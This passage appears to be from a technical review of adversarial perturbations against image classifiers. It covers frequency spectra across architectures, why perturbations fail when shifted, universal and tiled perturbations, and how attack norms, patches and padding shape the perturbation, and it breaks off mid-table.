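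The networks in this test were linear, which makes them easier to compare. Without a hidden signal, they classified only about 40% of the images correctly. The table shows the percentage they classified correctly with the signal.

| Network | Hidden layers | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.78 | 41.45 | 41.38 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100 | 46.37 | 41.21 |
| Full-width convolutional | 1 | 100 | 41.03 | 41.38 |
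| Full-width convolutional | 3 | 100 | 39.80 | 40.97 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 100 | 44.39 | 46.23 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 100 | 47.36 | 54.73 |
| Convolutional, small filters | 1 | 100 | 49.99 | 53.60 |
| Convolutional, small filters | 3 | 100 | 94.17 | 98.47 |

With three hidden layers and a high-frequency signal, the fully connected network gained almost no accuracy. Weight sharing with full-width filters did not help either. Small filters raised accuracy to 54.73% without weight sharing and to 98.47% with it. With only one hidden layer, small filters with weight sharing reached just 53.60%, so depth was also necessary.

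The columns are harder to compare with each other than the rows because Caro and colleagues scaled the signal differently in each band. The scaling allowed for how strong each band is in the images, and the factor for the high band was a thousandth of that for the low band. The convolutional network with small filters also found the medium-frequency signal nearly as well as the high-frequency one. Its advantage may therefore lie in finding weak signals outside the low frequencies rather than in a preference for the highest ones.

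Training time could also matter, because some designs may learn such signals faster than others. Gunasekar's theorem describes where the weights end up after unlimited training, but this experiment measured networks that had trained for a limited number of passes through the data, and not all at the same learning rate.

In another version of the test, the signal occupied frequencies chosen at random from the whole spectrum. Here full-width filters did help. When the signal used about a fifth of the frequencies, the linear fully connected network reached 53% and the full-width convolutional one 70%. When it used about a tenth, the fully connected network fell to 45% but the full-width one rose to 80%. This fits the idea that full-width convolutional networks favor solutions that use few frequencies. The network with small filters did best in both cases, scoring 97% and 92%.

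### Transformers with and without shared patch weights

A vision transformer contains almost no convolutions, but its first layer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, which amounts to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size. Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 pixels. They compared these transformers with a ResNet18, which they stopped training when it reached a similar accuracy, about 80%.

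Perturbations for all three transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet18. Smaller patches led to higher frequencies, as smaller filters had in the convolutional networks. Giving the first layer separate weights for each patch shifted the perturbations to lower frequencies for every patch size.

| Patch size | Accuracy, shared weights | Accuracy, separate weights |
|---|---|---|
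| 2 × 2 | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| 8 × 8 | 78.4% | 74.5% |

The networks with 4 by 4 patches make the best comparison because their accuracy is almost the same. In the other two pairs, the transformer with separate weights is less accurate, which could itself affect the frequencies of its perturbations. Caro and colleagues found that a ResNet18's perturbations moved from low to high frequencies during training, as its accuracy improved.

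Differences in accuracy also complicate some of the other comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network with small filters and ReLUs classified 63% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the other three designs. Part of the difference in frequency could therefore reflect how well each network had learned the task. The linear networks mostly had similar accuracies, so this objection applies less to their results.

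For ImageNet, the researchers used networks that others had trained. The purely convolutional networks again had the highest half-power frequencies, and the transformers had lower ones. Networks that combine convolutions with transformer layers fell in between, as did networks that process patches with fully connected layers. These networks differ in more than their architecture, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the results from the transformers the researchers trained themselves.

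### Does the uncertainty principle explain the high frequencies?

Caro and colleagues explain the effect of filter size by the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which says that a pattern cannot be narrow both in space and in frequency. Their proof uses an inequality of the form

‖w outside S‖ + ‖ŵ outside Ω‖ ≥ C · ‖w‖

where w is a filter, ŵ its spectrum, S a set of positions and Ω a set of frequencies. The constant C depends only on S and Ω. If Ω is the set of low frequencies and the filter fits inside S, the first term is zero, so some of the filter's energy must lie at high frequencies.

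The inequality only sets a minimum, however, and it holds for any band of frequencies. If Ω is the high frequencies instead, the same argument shows that a small filter must have some energy at low ones. The principle implies that small filters have broad spectra, but it doesn't determine which end is stronger.

The three-pixel averaging filter (1, 1, 1) has 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range. Reversing the sign of the middle weight gives (1, −1, 1), which has 92% in the upper half. Reversing the sign of every second weight mirrors the spectrum of any filter in this way, so every small filter that favours low frequencies has a counterpart of the same size that favours high frequencies.

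The proof then extends the claim from single filters to a stack of layers, using the rule that the low-frequency share of the whole stack is at most the product of the layers' shares. This rule is not true in general. It implies that two averaging filters in a row have at most 85% of their energy in the lower half of the frequencies, but they have 99%, because averaging twice smooths an image more than averaging once.

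Jagadeesan and colleagues' result for two-pixel filters gives a more accurate picture. The penalty for a given β is

2√D · √(min over α of Σ |β̂ₖ|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/D)))

where D is the number of pixels and α lies between −1 and 1. A value of α near 1 makes low frequencies cheap and high ones expensive, and a value near −1 does the opposite. The training images determine which is better. With the edge on the ring, training ends with a filter proportional to (1, −1), which favours high frequencies. With a bright bar two pixels wide, it ends with the averaging filter (1, 1).

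When the training data are one image and its negative, the filter depends on the sum found by multiplying each pixel by its right-hand neighbour and adding the products. The filter averages if this sum is positive and takes differences if it is negative. A single photograph would tend to favour averaging, because its neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. With many training images, a weighted difference between the classes takes the place of the single image, and that difference can be much less smooth than a photograph.

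A weaker version of the uncertainty argument holds. A small filter cannot isolate a narrow band of frequencies, so if low frequencies are useful for a task, a small filter lets through more high-frequency energy than a large one. A three-pixel averaging filter has 7.6% of its energy in the upper half of the frequency range, compared with 3.9% for a nine-pixel one. This leakage could explain part of the trend with filter size. But it should also occur on MNIST, where the architectures showed no difference, and it does not explain why locally connected networks behave differently from convolutional ones with equally small filters.

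The argument also assumes that a perturbation has much the same spectrum as the network's weights. Caro and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how closely the two spectra agree. It is 1 if the frequencies rank in the same order in both spectra and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.24 to 0.50, and were at most 0.36 for the linear networks.

They suggest that an attack needs only some of the features a network has learned. The l-infinity limit probably contributes too. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that taking the sign of the gradient turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, as when a smooth wave becomes a row of sharp-edged blocks. Whatever the reason, the spectrum of the weights only roughly predicts that of the perturbation.

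### How much depends on the images?

Maiya and colleagues argued that the frequency of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, rather than being inherently high or low. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD and computed which frequencies in the perturbation most influenced the output. These were mainly high for CIFAR-10, but low to middle for ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet.

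In a further experiment, networks were trained on images with part of their frequency content randomly removed, then tested on complete images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 networks apparently need very little low-frequency information, while ImageNet networks depend on it.

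CIFAR-10 images are also smaller than ImageNet photographs, so the researchers repeated the analysis with networks trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. The pattern stayed similar, and an l2 attack did not change it either. The researchers concluded that the dataset was responsible, and called the result independent of the model because a VGG-16 network produced the same pattern. But ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are both convolutional networks with small filters, so the test shows that the result does not depend on the particular convolutional design, but not what would happen without convolutions.

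The two groups' findings are compatible because Maiya and colleagues changed the images but kept the same type of network, while Caro and colleagues compared different networks within each dataset. A convolutional network's perturbations can have higher frequencies than a transformer's on ImageNet and still have lower frequencies than another convolutional network's on CIFAR-10.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports this reading. In its experiments, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations, while TinyImageNet networks were vulnerable mainly to low-frequency ones. When a model relied more on low frequencies, its perturbations also shifted towards them. The paper concludes that both the dataset and the model's frequency bias matter.

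Some of the disagreement comes from what "high frequency" means. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that the perturbations of a normally trained model were spread evenly over all frequencies. Such perturbations are high-frequency only compared with natural images, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. The paper also warns that removing high frequencies from the input does not make a model robust, since an attacker can search for errors at low frequencies instead.

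The way a network is trained can change the frequencies it uses, even with the same architecture and photographs. In *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) trained five copies of a VGG11 network on images from five ImageNet classes. One copy saw the ordinary images, and the others saw adversarial examples or randomly resized, shifted or rotated images. They then searched for the smallest set of input frequencies that would preserve each network's performance.

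Networks trained on adversarial examples or resized images relied more on low frequencies than the ordinary network did, while the one trained on rotated images relied more on high frequencies. Training on shifted images had a mixed effect. Karantzas and colleagues measured which frequencies the networks needed for classification, not the spectra of perturbations against them. But if perturbations at least partly follow what a network has learned, an experiment comparing architectures also has to use the same training images, altered in the same way.

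## If the network ignores position, why do most perturbations fail when they are moved?

Translation invariance is a property of the complete input. If x is an image, δ its perturbation and T a shift, shifting the perturbed image moves both parts together:

T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ)

A translation-invariant network gives x + δ the same score as T(x + δ), where the image and the perturbation shift together. Invariance doesn't determine the score of x + T(δ), where only the perturbation moves, because that input isn't a shifted copy of x + δ.

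### The image decides where a pattern works

The ring of eight pixels can illustrate the difference. We keep the filter (1, −1) but subtract 0.3 from each response before the ReLU, so a unit is active only where brightness drops by more than 0.3 from one pixel to the next. The network adds the eight outputs and detects a bar if the sum is above 0.2.

| Input | Pixels | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
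| Image | 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0.3 | Bar |
| Image with perturbation | 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.7 0.3 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0.1 | No bar |
| Both moved by three pixels | 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.7 0.3 | 0.1 | No bar |
| Only the perturbation moved | 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 0.2 0.2 0.1 0.3 | 0.3 | Bar |

The perturbation softens the right edge of the bar by 0.1 on each side. Only the unit at that edge is active, so the input gradient is 1 at pixel 4, −1 at pixel 5 and zero everywhere else. On the plain background, the same pattern is too faint to activate any unit, so the score doesn't change.

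This network uses one filter at every position and is exactly invariant to circular shifts, but its perturbation is localised and fails when moved. This is because the gradient depends on the image, so when the bar moves, the place where an attack works moves with it. The same applies to a photograph, where each region activates different units.

An invariant network gives x + T(δ) the same score as T⁻¹(x) + δ, where T⁻¹ is the reverse shift, because the second input is the first shifted back by the same distance. Moving the perturbation to the right is therefore equivalent to moving the image to the left. If a perturbation works only on its own image in its original position, there is no reason to expect it to work after the move, though one that works on many different images is more likely to.

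### A shift test on photographs

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tried this with real photographs in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten broad classes, such as birds, felines and trucks, each made up of six ImageNet classes. The network classified 95.7% of unaltered test images correctly. The attacks were targeted, so they counted as successful only if the network chose one particular class.

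The team used PGD to compute ordinary perturbations, each for a single image, and universal ones, which were found by minimising the average loss over many images. Both kinds were limited to an l2 norm of 6.0 or an l-infinity norm of 8/255. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, an l2 norm of 6.0 corresponds to a typical change of about four of the 255 brightness steps in each colour value.

Park and colleagues took 256 test images and chose "bird" as the target class. They moved each ordinary perturbation across its own image in steps of four pixels, horizontally and vertically, using circular shifts. When the shift exceeded eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10%, the chance level for ten classes. If all ten classes are equally common in the sample, the network would classify about 10% of the images as birds without any perturbation.

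On average, ten universal perturbations kept part of their effect after shifts of various lengths. Shifting without wrap-around changed the results little for either kind of perturbation.

Strides probably don't explain why the ordinary perturbations failed. In a ResNet-18 the strides multiply to 32, so moving a perturbation by 32 pixels leaves its alignment with the network's grid of positions unchanged. If misalignment were the problem, the attack should work again at that distance, but Park and colleagues report chance-level success beyond eight pixels and mention no exception at 32.

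The test covers only targeted attacks, however. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so an untargeted perturbation might tolerate larger shifts.

### Why universal perturbations can be moved

Park and colleagues sketch an argument for why universal perturbations should tolerate shifts:

1. A universal perturbation δ works on most images. A shifted photograph T(x) is still a plausible photograph, so δ should usually work on T(x) as well.
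2. If the network is roughly translation invariant, it classifies T(x) + δ much like the same picture shifted back, which is x + T⁻¹(δ).
3. The moved perturbation T⁻¹(δ) therefore works on x. Since x could be almost any image, T⁻¹(δ) is itself universal.

(The paper writes T(δ) where the reverse shift belongs, but this makes no difference because the argument covers shifts in every direction.)

Both assumptions affect how often the moved perturbation is guaranteed to work. If δ works on 80% of shifted images, and shifting a perturbed image changes the network's answer in at most 15% of cases, then the moved perturbation must work on at least 65% of the original images.

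Neither assumption holds exactly. Photographers tend to center their subject, so a shifted photograph is slightly less typical than the original, and wrap-around adds a visible seam. Convolutional networks are also only approximately invariant to shifts. Singla and colleagues measured shift consistency on unaltered images, and a network may be less consistent on perturbed ones. Park and colleagues also ignore effects at the limits of the pixel range, such as rounding. These gaps may explain why the universal perturbations survived only partly.

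Park and colleagues computed the perturbations on a fixed set of unaltered images, so the ability to survive shifts did not come from using shifted images at that stage. However, they trained the network with standard data augmentation, which may have made it more invariant than its architecture alone would.

For an ordinary perturbation, the argument fails at the first step, since nothing suggests that a pattern computed for x should also work on T(x). The argument also doesn't show that universal perturbations repeat, because a single bird's head on an otherwise empty background could meet every condition if the network recognises it anywhere in the frame.

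Some perturbations fall between ordinary and universal ones. Park and colleagues computed single perturbations for varying numbers of images, and recognisable shapes became obvious only with about 64 images or more. They also computed perturbations on many altered versions of one photograph. These perturbations looked like universal ones but were less distinct and worked less well on other images.

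### How much of the effect comes from one region?

The universal perturbations for the ten classes, when magnified, contained what looked like birds, dog and cat heads, mushrooms and outlines of cars. To find out whether these shapes caused the effect, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of each perturbation and tested each patch alone. Each patch covers about 13% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The most successful patches were those in which a person could best recognise the target class.

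With an l2 budget the patches differed widely in strength, so the researchers scaled them all up to the norm of the strongest one. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes most patches stronger than they were in the original perturbation. Patches from the l-infinity budget needed no scaling. The researchers judged by eye which patches looked like a bird or a cat.

The l-infinity results show that a perturbation's energy can be spread out even when much of its effect comes from a small region. Patches with low success rates had about the same norm as successful ones, as expected when the budget limits each pixel separately. Under an l2 budget, patches with low success rates also had much smaller norms.

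The weak patches still helped, though. The perturbation worked less well when Park and colleagues set them to zero or replaced them with copies of the most successful patch. If the network simply added up evidence, those copies should have helped. Park and colleagues suggest that the weak patches interact nonlinearly with the rest of the perturbation, but did not find out how.

### Textures that outweigh the photograph

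*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) began the study of universal perturbations on photographs. Its algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't yet fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then brings the total perturbation back within the size limit. It repeats this until the perturbation fools the network on enough images.

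Perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images for six convolutional networks. With pixel changes of up to 10 out of 255, they changed the answer on 78% to 94% of 50,000 other ImageNet images. An analysis of one of the networks, GoogLeNet, found that its wrong answers were concentrated on a few dominant labels, so images of many different classes received the same label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran the algorithm five times on GoogLeNet with the images in a different order. The five perturbations looked alike, but their normalised inner products were at most 0.1. This measure, which multiplies two perturbations pixel by pixel and adds up the results, is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The team interpreted the low values as a sign that the perturbations were diverse.

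Park and colleagues doubted this interpretation because a pattern can have an inner product of zero with a shifted copy of itself. This happens, for example, when two light pixels alternate with two dark ones and the pattern moves by one pixel. When Park and colleagues computed universal perturbations from different starting points, the results looked similar. Adding a penalty to force more variety mostly rearranged the shapes rather than changing them. We would expect this if the network responds to certain textures and their exact position matters less.

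In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured how much such textures influence the network's output compared with the image. They recorded VGG19's scores for all classes when they fed it the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together. They then calculated how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part.

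A first check of the method used the sums of 1,000 random pairs of photographs. The network gave 445 of these sums the same class as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph also had the higher correlation.

| Perturbation added to the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the perturbation | Correlation of the sum with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | Higher | Close to zero |
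| Universal, untargeted | Higher, by less | Lower |
| Ordinary, computed for this photograph | Weak | Higher |

When a targeted universal perturbation is added to a photograph, the photograph hardly affects the network's scores, although it is all that a person sees. Zhang and colleagues describe the photograph as noise added to the perturbation. An ordinary perturbation bears little resemblance to the target class when the network receives it alone. In their account, it forms the features of that class only when combined with its image. The main comparison uses one photograph and one target class, "sea lion", and a supplement gives more examples.

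This difference could explain the results of the shift test. For an invariant network, moving a perturbation has the same effect as moving the image behind it. If the scores hardly depend on the image, they should hardly depend on its position either. An ordinary perturbation works only in combination with particular edges and textures, and a shift of more than eight pixels apparently separates it from them.

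Experiments with different training images support this view. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations from three other photograph collections and tested them on ImageNet. Perturbations computed from ImageNet or any of the other collections changed VGG16's prediction to the target class for 73% to 75% of images. Those computed from white images or random noise were less effective, so the background matters somewhat.

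### Different textures in the middle and at the border

Universal perturbations computed on real photographs look different in different parts of the frame, which we would not expect if neither the photographs nor the network favoured any position. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations with six loss functions under the same conditions. The patterns varied with the loss function but hardly with the image collection. Their texture was uniform in the middle and looked more like objects near the border. In targeted perturbations for the class "goose", the fine patterns associated with geese were also mainly near the border.

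Weng and colleagues think most perturbations fail when they are moved because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle. If so, the position dependence comes from the images. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by computing perturbations from photographs with objects in the corners.

*Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a perturbation for ResNet50. The perturbation's four corners looked like coral, and its middle less so. The network classified the perturbation alone as coral, and a heat map of the areas that contributed most to this classification also highlighted the corners. The perturbation changed the network's classification of 80.3% of ImageNet validation images.

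Copying the top left quarter of the perturbation into the middle raised this rate to 81.1%. Filling the middle instead with four copies of one sixteenth of the perturbation raised the rate to 84.3%.

Copying strong patches helped here but hurt in Park and colleagues' experiment. Park and colleagues counted a success only when the network chose one particular class out of ten, while Huang and colleagues counted any changed answer among 1,000 classes. A perturbation that pushes images into various wrong classes would therefore succeed only in Huang and colleagues' test. Both results come from editing finished perturbations by hand, which may disrupt how their parts work together.

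### What happens when the pattern has to repeat?

Huang and colleagues next built the repetition into the attack. Their method computes one small tile and fills the image with copies of it, so the result repeats exactly. The table shows the percentage of changed answers on ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 10 out of 255:

| Copies | Tile width (pixels) | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | MobileNet-v2 |
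|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 224 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 66.1 | 94.1 |
| 2 × 2 | 112 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 97.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 56 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 97.3 |
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 92.7 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| 16 × 16 | 14 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 97.5 |
| 32 × 32 | 7 | 54.0 | 79.4 | 51.2 | 74.7 |

Repeating a tile made the attack stronger on all four networks until the tiles became very small. With an l2 budget, the best tiles were even smaller, at 14 pixels wide for three networks and 7 for the fourth. That budget was large, though, allowing a typical change of about 26 out of 255 in each colour value.

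These results may seem odd because an attack that doesn't require repetition can still produce a repeated pattern, so an ideal search with unlimited images could never do worse without the requirement. Huang and colleagues argue that the full search space is too large, so the ordinary attack leaves parts of the perturbation as meaningless noise. A perturbation for a colour image of this size has 150,528 values, while a tile 28 pixels wide has 2,352.

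Tiling also makes better use of the training images. The gradient for a tile is the sum of the gradients at all its copies, so with 64 copies, the attack learns from each image how the tile works in 64 places. As expected, the advantage was greatest when images were scarce. With 100 training images, ten from each of ten classes, the success rate on ResNet50 rose from 25.8% without repetition to 87.8% with 8 × 8 tiles. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less overfitting.

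Huang and colleagues also tested 2 × 2 tilings with only one tile left in place. The single tile changed 19% to 23% of ResNet50's predictions, compared with 87.2% for all four tiles. This fits a network that adds up evidence over positions and is hard to reconcile with one that uses only the strongest response.

The position of the copies also mattered. With 4 × 4 tiles, the four in the middle changed 33.5% of the answers, but the four along any one side changed only 19% to 24%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the central tiles cover the object.

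Repetition also helps outside convolutional networks. When Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for a vision transformer, the success rate rose from 21.4% without repetition to 76.8% with 2 × 2 tiles. Tiling may therefore help partly because it simplifies the search, whatever the network. They did not include a fully connected network, which would have been a useful comparison.

### Which perturbations does the claim of repetition fit?

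The shift test can also detect repetition. If a pattern repeats exactly every P pixels around the whole image, moving it by P pixels leaves it unchanged, so its success rate would recover at every multiple of P. The success rate of Park and colleagues' ordinary perturbations stayed at chance level beyond eight pixels, so these perturbations cannot have been exact repetitions of a small pattern. They may still have contained a faint repeated component, like the frequency grid that Kapoor and colleagues found, but it was not enough to produce the target class.

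For perturbations against photographs, the claim therefore fits universal ones better than image-specific ones, but still only loosely. Similar textures appear in several places, but they differ between the middle and the border, and some regions have much more effect than others. Exact repetition appears when the attacker requires it, as in Huang and colleagues' method.

The striped perturbation of Benz and colleagues was an ordinary perturbation, but most of its image was plain grey, so moving the perturbation hardly changes what lies behind it. We should therefore expect it to survive a shift much better than an ordinary perturbation on a photograph. A repeat of the stripe experiment could test this by sliding the perturbation across the grey image and recording how often the network still errs.

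## How much of the pattern comes from the attack, the padding and the patches?

A perturbation reflects the network's input gradient, but the attack determines how that gradient is turned into pixel changes. Given the same gradient, one attack may change a single pixel while another changes the whole image. Padding, strides and the patches of a vision transformer also create patterns in the perturbation that are easy to mistake for effects of translation invariance.

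### One gradient under three norms

For example, a linear score on five pixels might have the input gradient (5, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0). The table shows, for each norm, the smallest perturbation that raises the score by 1.

| Norm | Changes to the five pixels | Share of energy in pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.161, 0.161, 0.161, 0.161, 0 | 25% |
| l2 | 0.192, 0.038, 0.004, 0.004, 0 | 96% |
| l1 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% |

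The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel, so once pixel 1 has changed by 0.161, changing three more pixels by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. Under l2, a pixel's contribution grows with the square of its change, and the smallest successful perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Under l1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm in every pixel, so the smallest successful perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest gradient.

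The fifth pixel has no effect on the score, but PGD can still change it. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and a pixel with zero gradient keeps its starting value.

Even tiny weights left over from initialization in a fully connected network can spread an l-infinity perturbation over the whole image. Suppose the input gradient has size 1 in the 100 pixels where the training images differed, and size 0.01 in the other 684. An l2 attack puts 99.9% of its energy into the 100 pixels. An l-infinity attack puts only 13% there and 87% into the other 684, which contribute 6% of the change in the score.

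Benz and colleagues used l2 attacks on both of their small networks, so the choice of norm can't explain why the convolutional network's perturbation covered the image while the fully connected network's stayed in the middle. But the contrast might disappear with an l-infinity attack.

The norm has a similar effect on trained convolutional networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 20-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the size of the change at each pixel over the successful attacks on 1,000 test images. With an l2 limit of 0.5, the changes were mainly in the centre of the image, probably because CIFAR-10 photographs usually show their object there. With an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the changes were much more even, except near the edges. Because these are averages over many images, they show where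 changes tend to be largest but not whether any single perturbation repeats.

### Marks left by the attack method

Attacks also differ in the loss they use and in how they use its gradient. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared four variants on a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, all aimed at a chosen wrong class. The first followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the second used only the sign of that gradient. The third raised the target class's score, and the fourth raised that score relative to the strongest competing class.

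For a fair comparison, the researchers scaled every step so that its absolute changes added up to the same total. Changing the prediction to the target class then took 55 steps on average with the plain cross-entropy gradient and 116 with its sign. The five-pixel example shows why the sign took more steps. A step with a total change of 1 raises the score by 4.2 along the gradient but by only 1.55 along its sign, because the sign step puts half of its change on the two pixels with a gradient of 0.1.

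Ozbulak and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish attacked images from genuine ones. A ResNet-18 was right 96% of the time when the attack used the sign of the gradient and 79% of the time when it used the gradient itself. A poster by Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, reports that each of four attacks on a ResNet50 had its own perturbation pattern, although none of the attacks specified where to change the image. The poster shows these patterns in pictures but doesn't measure how much they differ.

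Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, measured how recognisable an attack is. They applied five attacks to four convolutional networks and trained a ResNet18 to identify which attack was used, if any. On CIFAR-10, it was correct 57.5% of the time from the image alone and 94.2% when also given the perturbation. Random guessing among the six answers would be correct about 17% of the time.

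Some of these attacks are easy to tell apart, since one changes only a small square and others use different norms. Comparing PGD with the l-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack is more informative, because Souri and colleagues gave both the same limits of 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. The classifier recognised PGD in 99.9% of cases and the Carlini-Wagner attack in 71.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 99.7% and 92.7%. The algorithm therefore makes a detectable difference to the perturbation even when the norm and the limit are the same. That difference doesn't have to be a visible shape. For example, PGD's sign steps push many pixels exactly to the limit, which a classifier could learn to detect.

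### An attack that smooths its own perturbation

Some attacks change the pattern by design. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, averaged the loss over slightly shifted copies of an image, so that the result would depend less on the particular network they attacked. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so they assumed that small shifts hardly change the gradient. The average then becomes

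W ∗ (gradient at the original image)

where W is a small grid of averaging weights and ∗ stands for convolution. Convolving with W blurs the gradient. The perturbations against Inception v3, a convolutional network, became smoother as the grid grew larger.

Blurring suppresses fine patterns much more than coarse ones. A plain average over 15 pixels reduces stripes one pixel wide to a fifteenth of their amplitude, but leaves stripes 28 pixels wide at full amplitude in the middle of each stripe. If the attack then takes the sign, the strongest remaining pattern determines the sign at most pixels.

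This smoothness comes from the attack's blurring step, although the name "translation-invariant attack" could suggest that it comes from translation invariance in the network. An exactly invariant network has the same loss for every shifted copy of an image, so averaging the loss over those copies doesn't make the loss or its gradient smoother. The rule proved by Crabbé and van der Schaar implies that the gradient of such a network moves with the image, whereas Dong and colleagues assume that it stays in place. They checked that the loss of four networks changed little for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this doesn't show that the gradient stays in place.

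### Convolutional networks can fail after very local changes

Small local changes can also fool convolutional networks, so the spread-out pattern is weaker evidence about the architecture than it would be if only spread-out perturbations worked. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) studies sparse perturbations, which change few pixels by a large amount. An l1 attack on VGG-16 fooled the network on almost all ImageNet images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

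But many of these changes were impossible because they made pixels brighter than white or darker than black. When Modas moved the values back into the valid range, the success rate dropped to 13%. A valid perturbation has to change more pixels. In the five-pixel example, if pixel 1 can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, it contributes half the required change in the score, and pixel 2 must rise by 0.5 to supply the rest.

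Modas designed an attack that accounts for this limit, and judged by eye that the changed pixels tended to lie on meaningful features of the image. He also found that networks trained to withstand l-infinity perturbations were not robust to sparse ones. He took this as a sign that the two kinds of attack exploit different image features. If so, the norm affects which features an attack exploits as well as how it distributes its energy.

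A localised perturbation can also be a visible patch. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, away from the main object. In their first experiment, they computed each patch for one photograph and one position near a corner, and allowed pixel values outside the valid range. Inception v3 then assigned the image to the wrong class they had chosen with at least 90% confidence in 79% of 110 attempts, or in 75 of 100 according to another passage of the paper.

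Moving one of these patches by a single pixel restored the original answer, even though the network uses the same filters everywhere. Karmon and colleagues then computed patches to work on many images and at random positions. With pixel values inside the valid range, such a patch in the bottom right corner made the target class the most likely one in 74.1% of attempts on new photographs.

Success varied with the target class. On photographs of bananas, the patches succeeded 98% of the time when the target was "baseball" and 6% when it was "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suspect that a class with large-scale structure is harder to imitate in a small area.

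The researchers also followed the gradient over the whole image to restore the correct answer. Much of the resulting change lay outside the patch, and in some images little of it lay inside. The perturbation was local because the attack confined it to a square, even though the gradient for the same image extended beyond that square.

Patches have a large l2 norm. If a patch typically changes colour values by 0.3, its norm is about 22, whereas the perturbations Benz and colleagues used against ten ImageNet networks had average norms of 0.30 to 0.47. The comparison is rough, because Karmon and colleagues designed their patches to produce a particular wrong class with high confidence. Still, patches show only that local perturbations are possible, and an attacker with a tight l2 limit might not choose one.

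### How an averaging network can fail in both ways

A local patch can change the prediction of a network that averages evidence over all positions, because ReLU responses have no upper limit. Suppose a patch affects 2% of the positions, and the correct class leads by 1 at all the others. To change the prediction, the patch must make the wrong class lead by more than 49 at the positions it affects. Units in deeper layers respond to larger regions, so the patch affects more positions than it covers, which reduces the lead it needs at each one.

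Measurements in *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) fit this account. The paper compares the features of attacked and unaltered images at each position of a feature map, averaged over 1,000 images. Patches changed the features around them, while ordinary adversarial noise changed features over the whole map. At the positions they reached, the patches changed the features more than the noise did.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) gives an example of the spread-out case. It follows a PGD attack with the target class "sombrero" through 20 steps and records which class each position would predict before the network averages across positions. The attack changed predictions at individual positions until those favouring "sombrero" outweighed the rest.

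An attack on an averaging network can produce a very strong response in a few places or weaker responses in many. An l-infinity limit rules out large changes to any pixel but lets the attack change every pixel slightly, whereas a limit on the number of changed pixels allows large changes to only a few.

### What padding does at the edges

Gavrikov and Keuper compared four ways of filling in the pixels beyond the edge of an image: zeros, copies of the edge pixels (replicate), a mirror image of the pixels near the edge (reflect), and pixels from the opposite side (circular).

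The choice can affect the gradient even in a single layer. Take a row of five pixels and the filter (−1, 2, −1), and let the score be the sum of the five outputs:

| Padding | Gradient at the five pixels |
|---|---|
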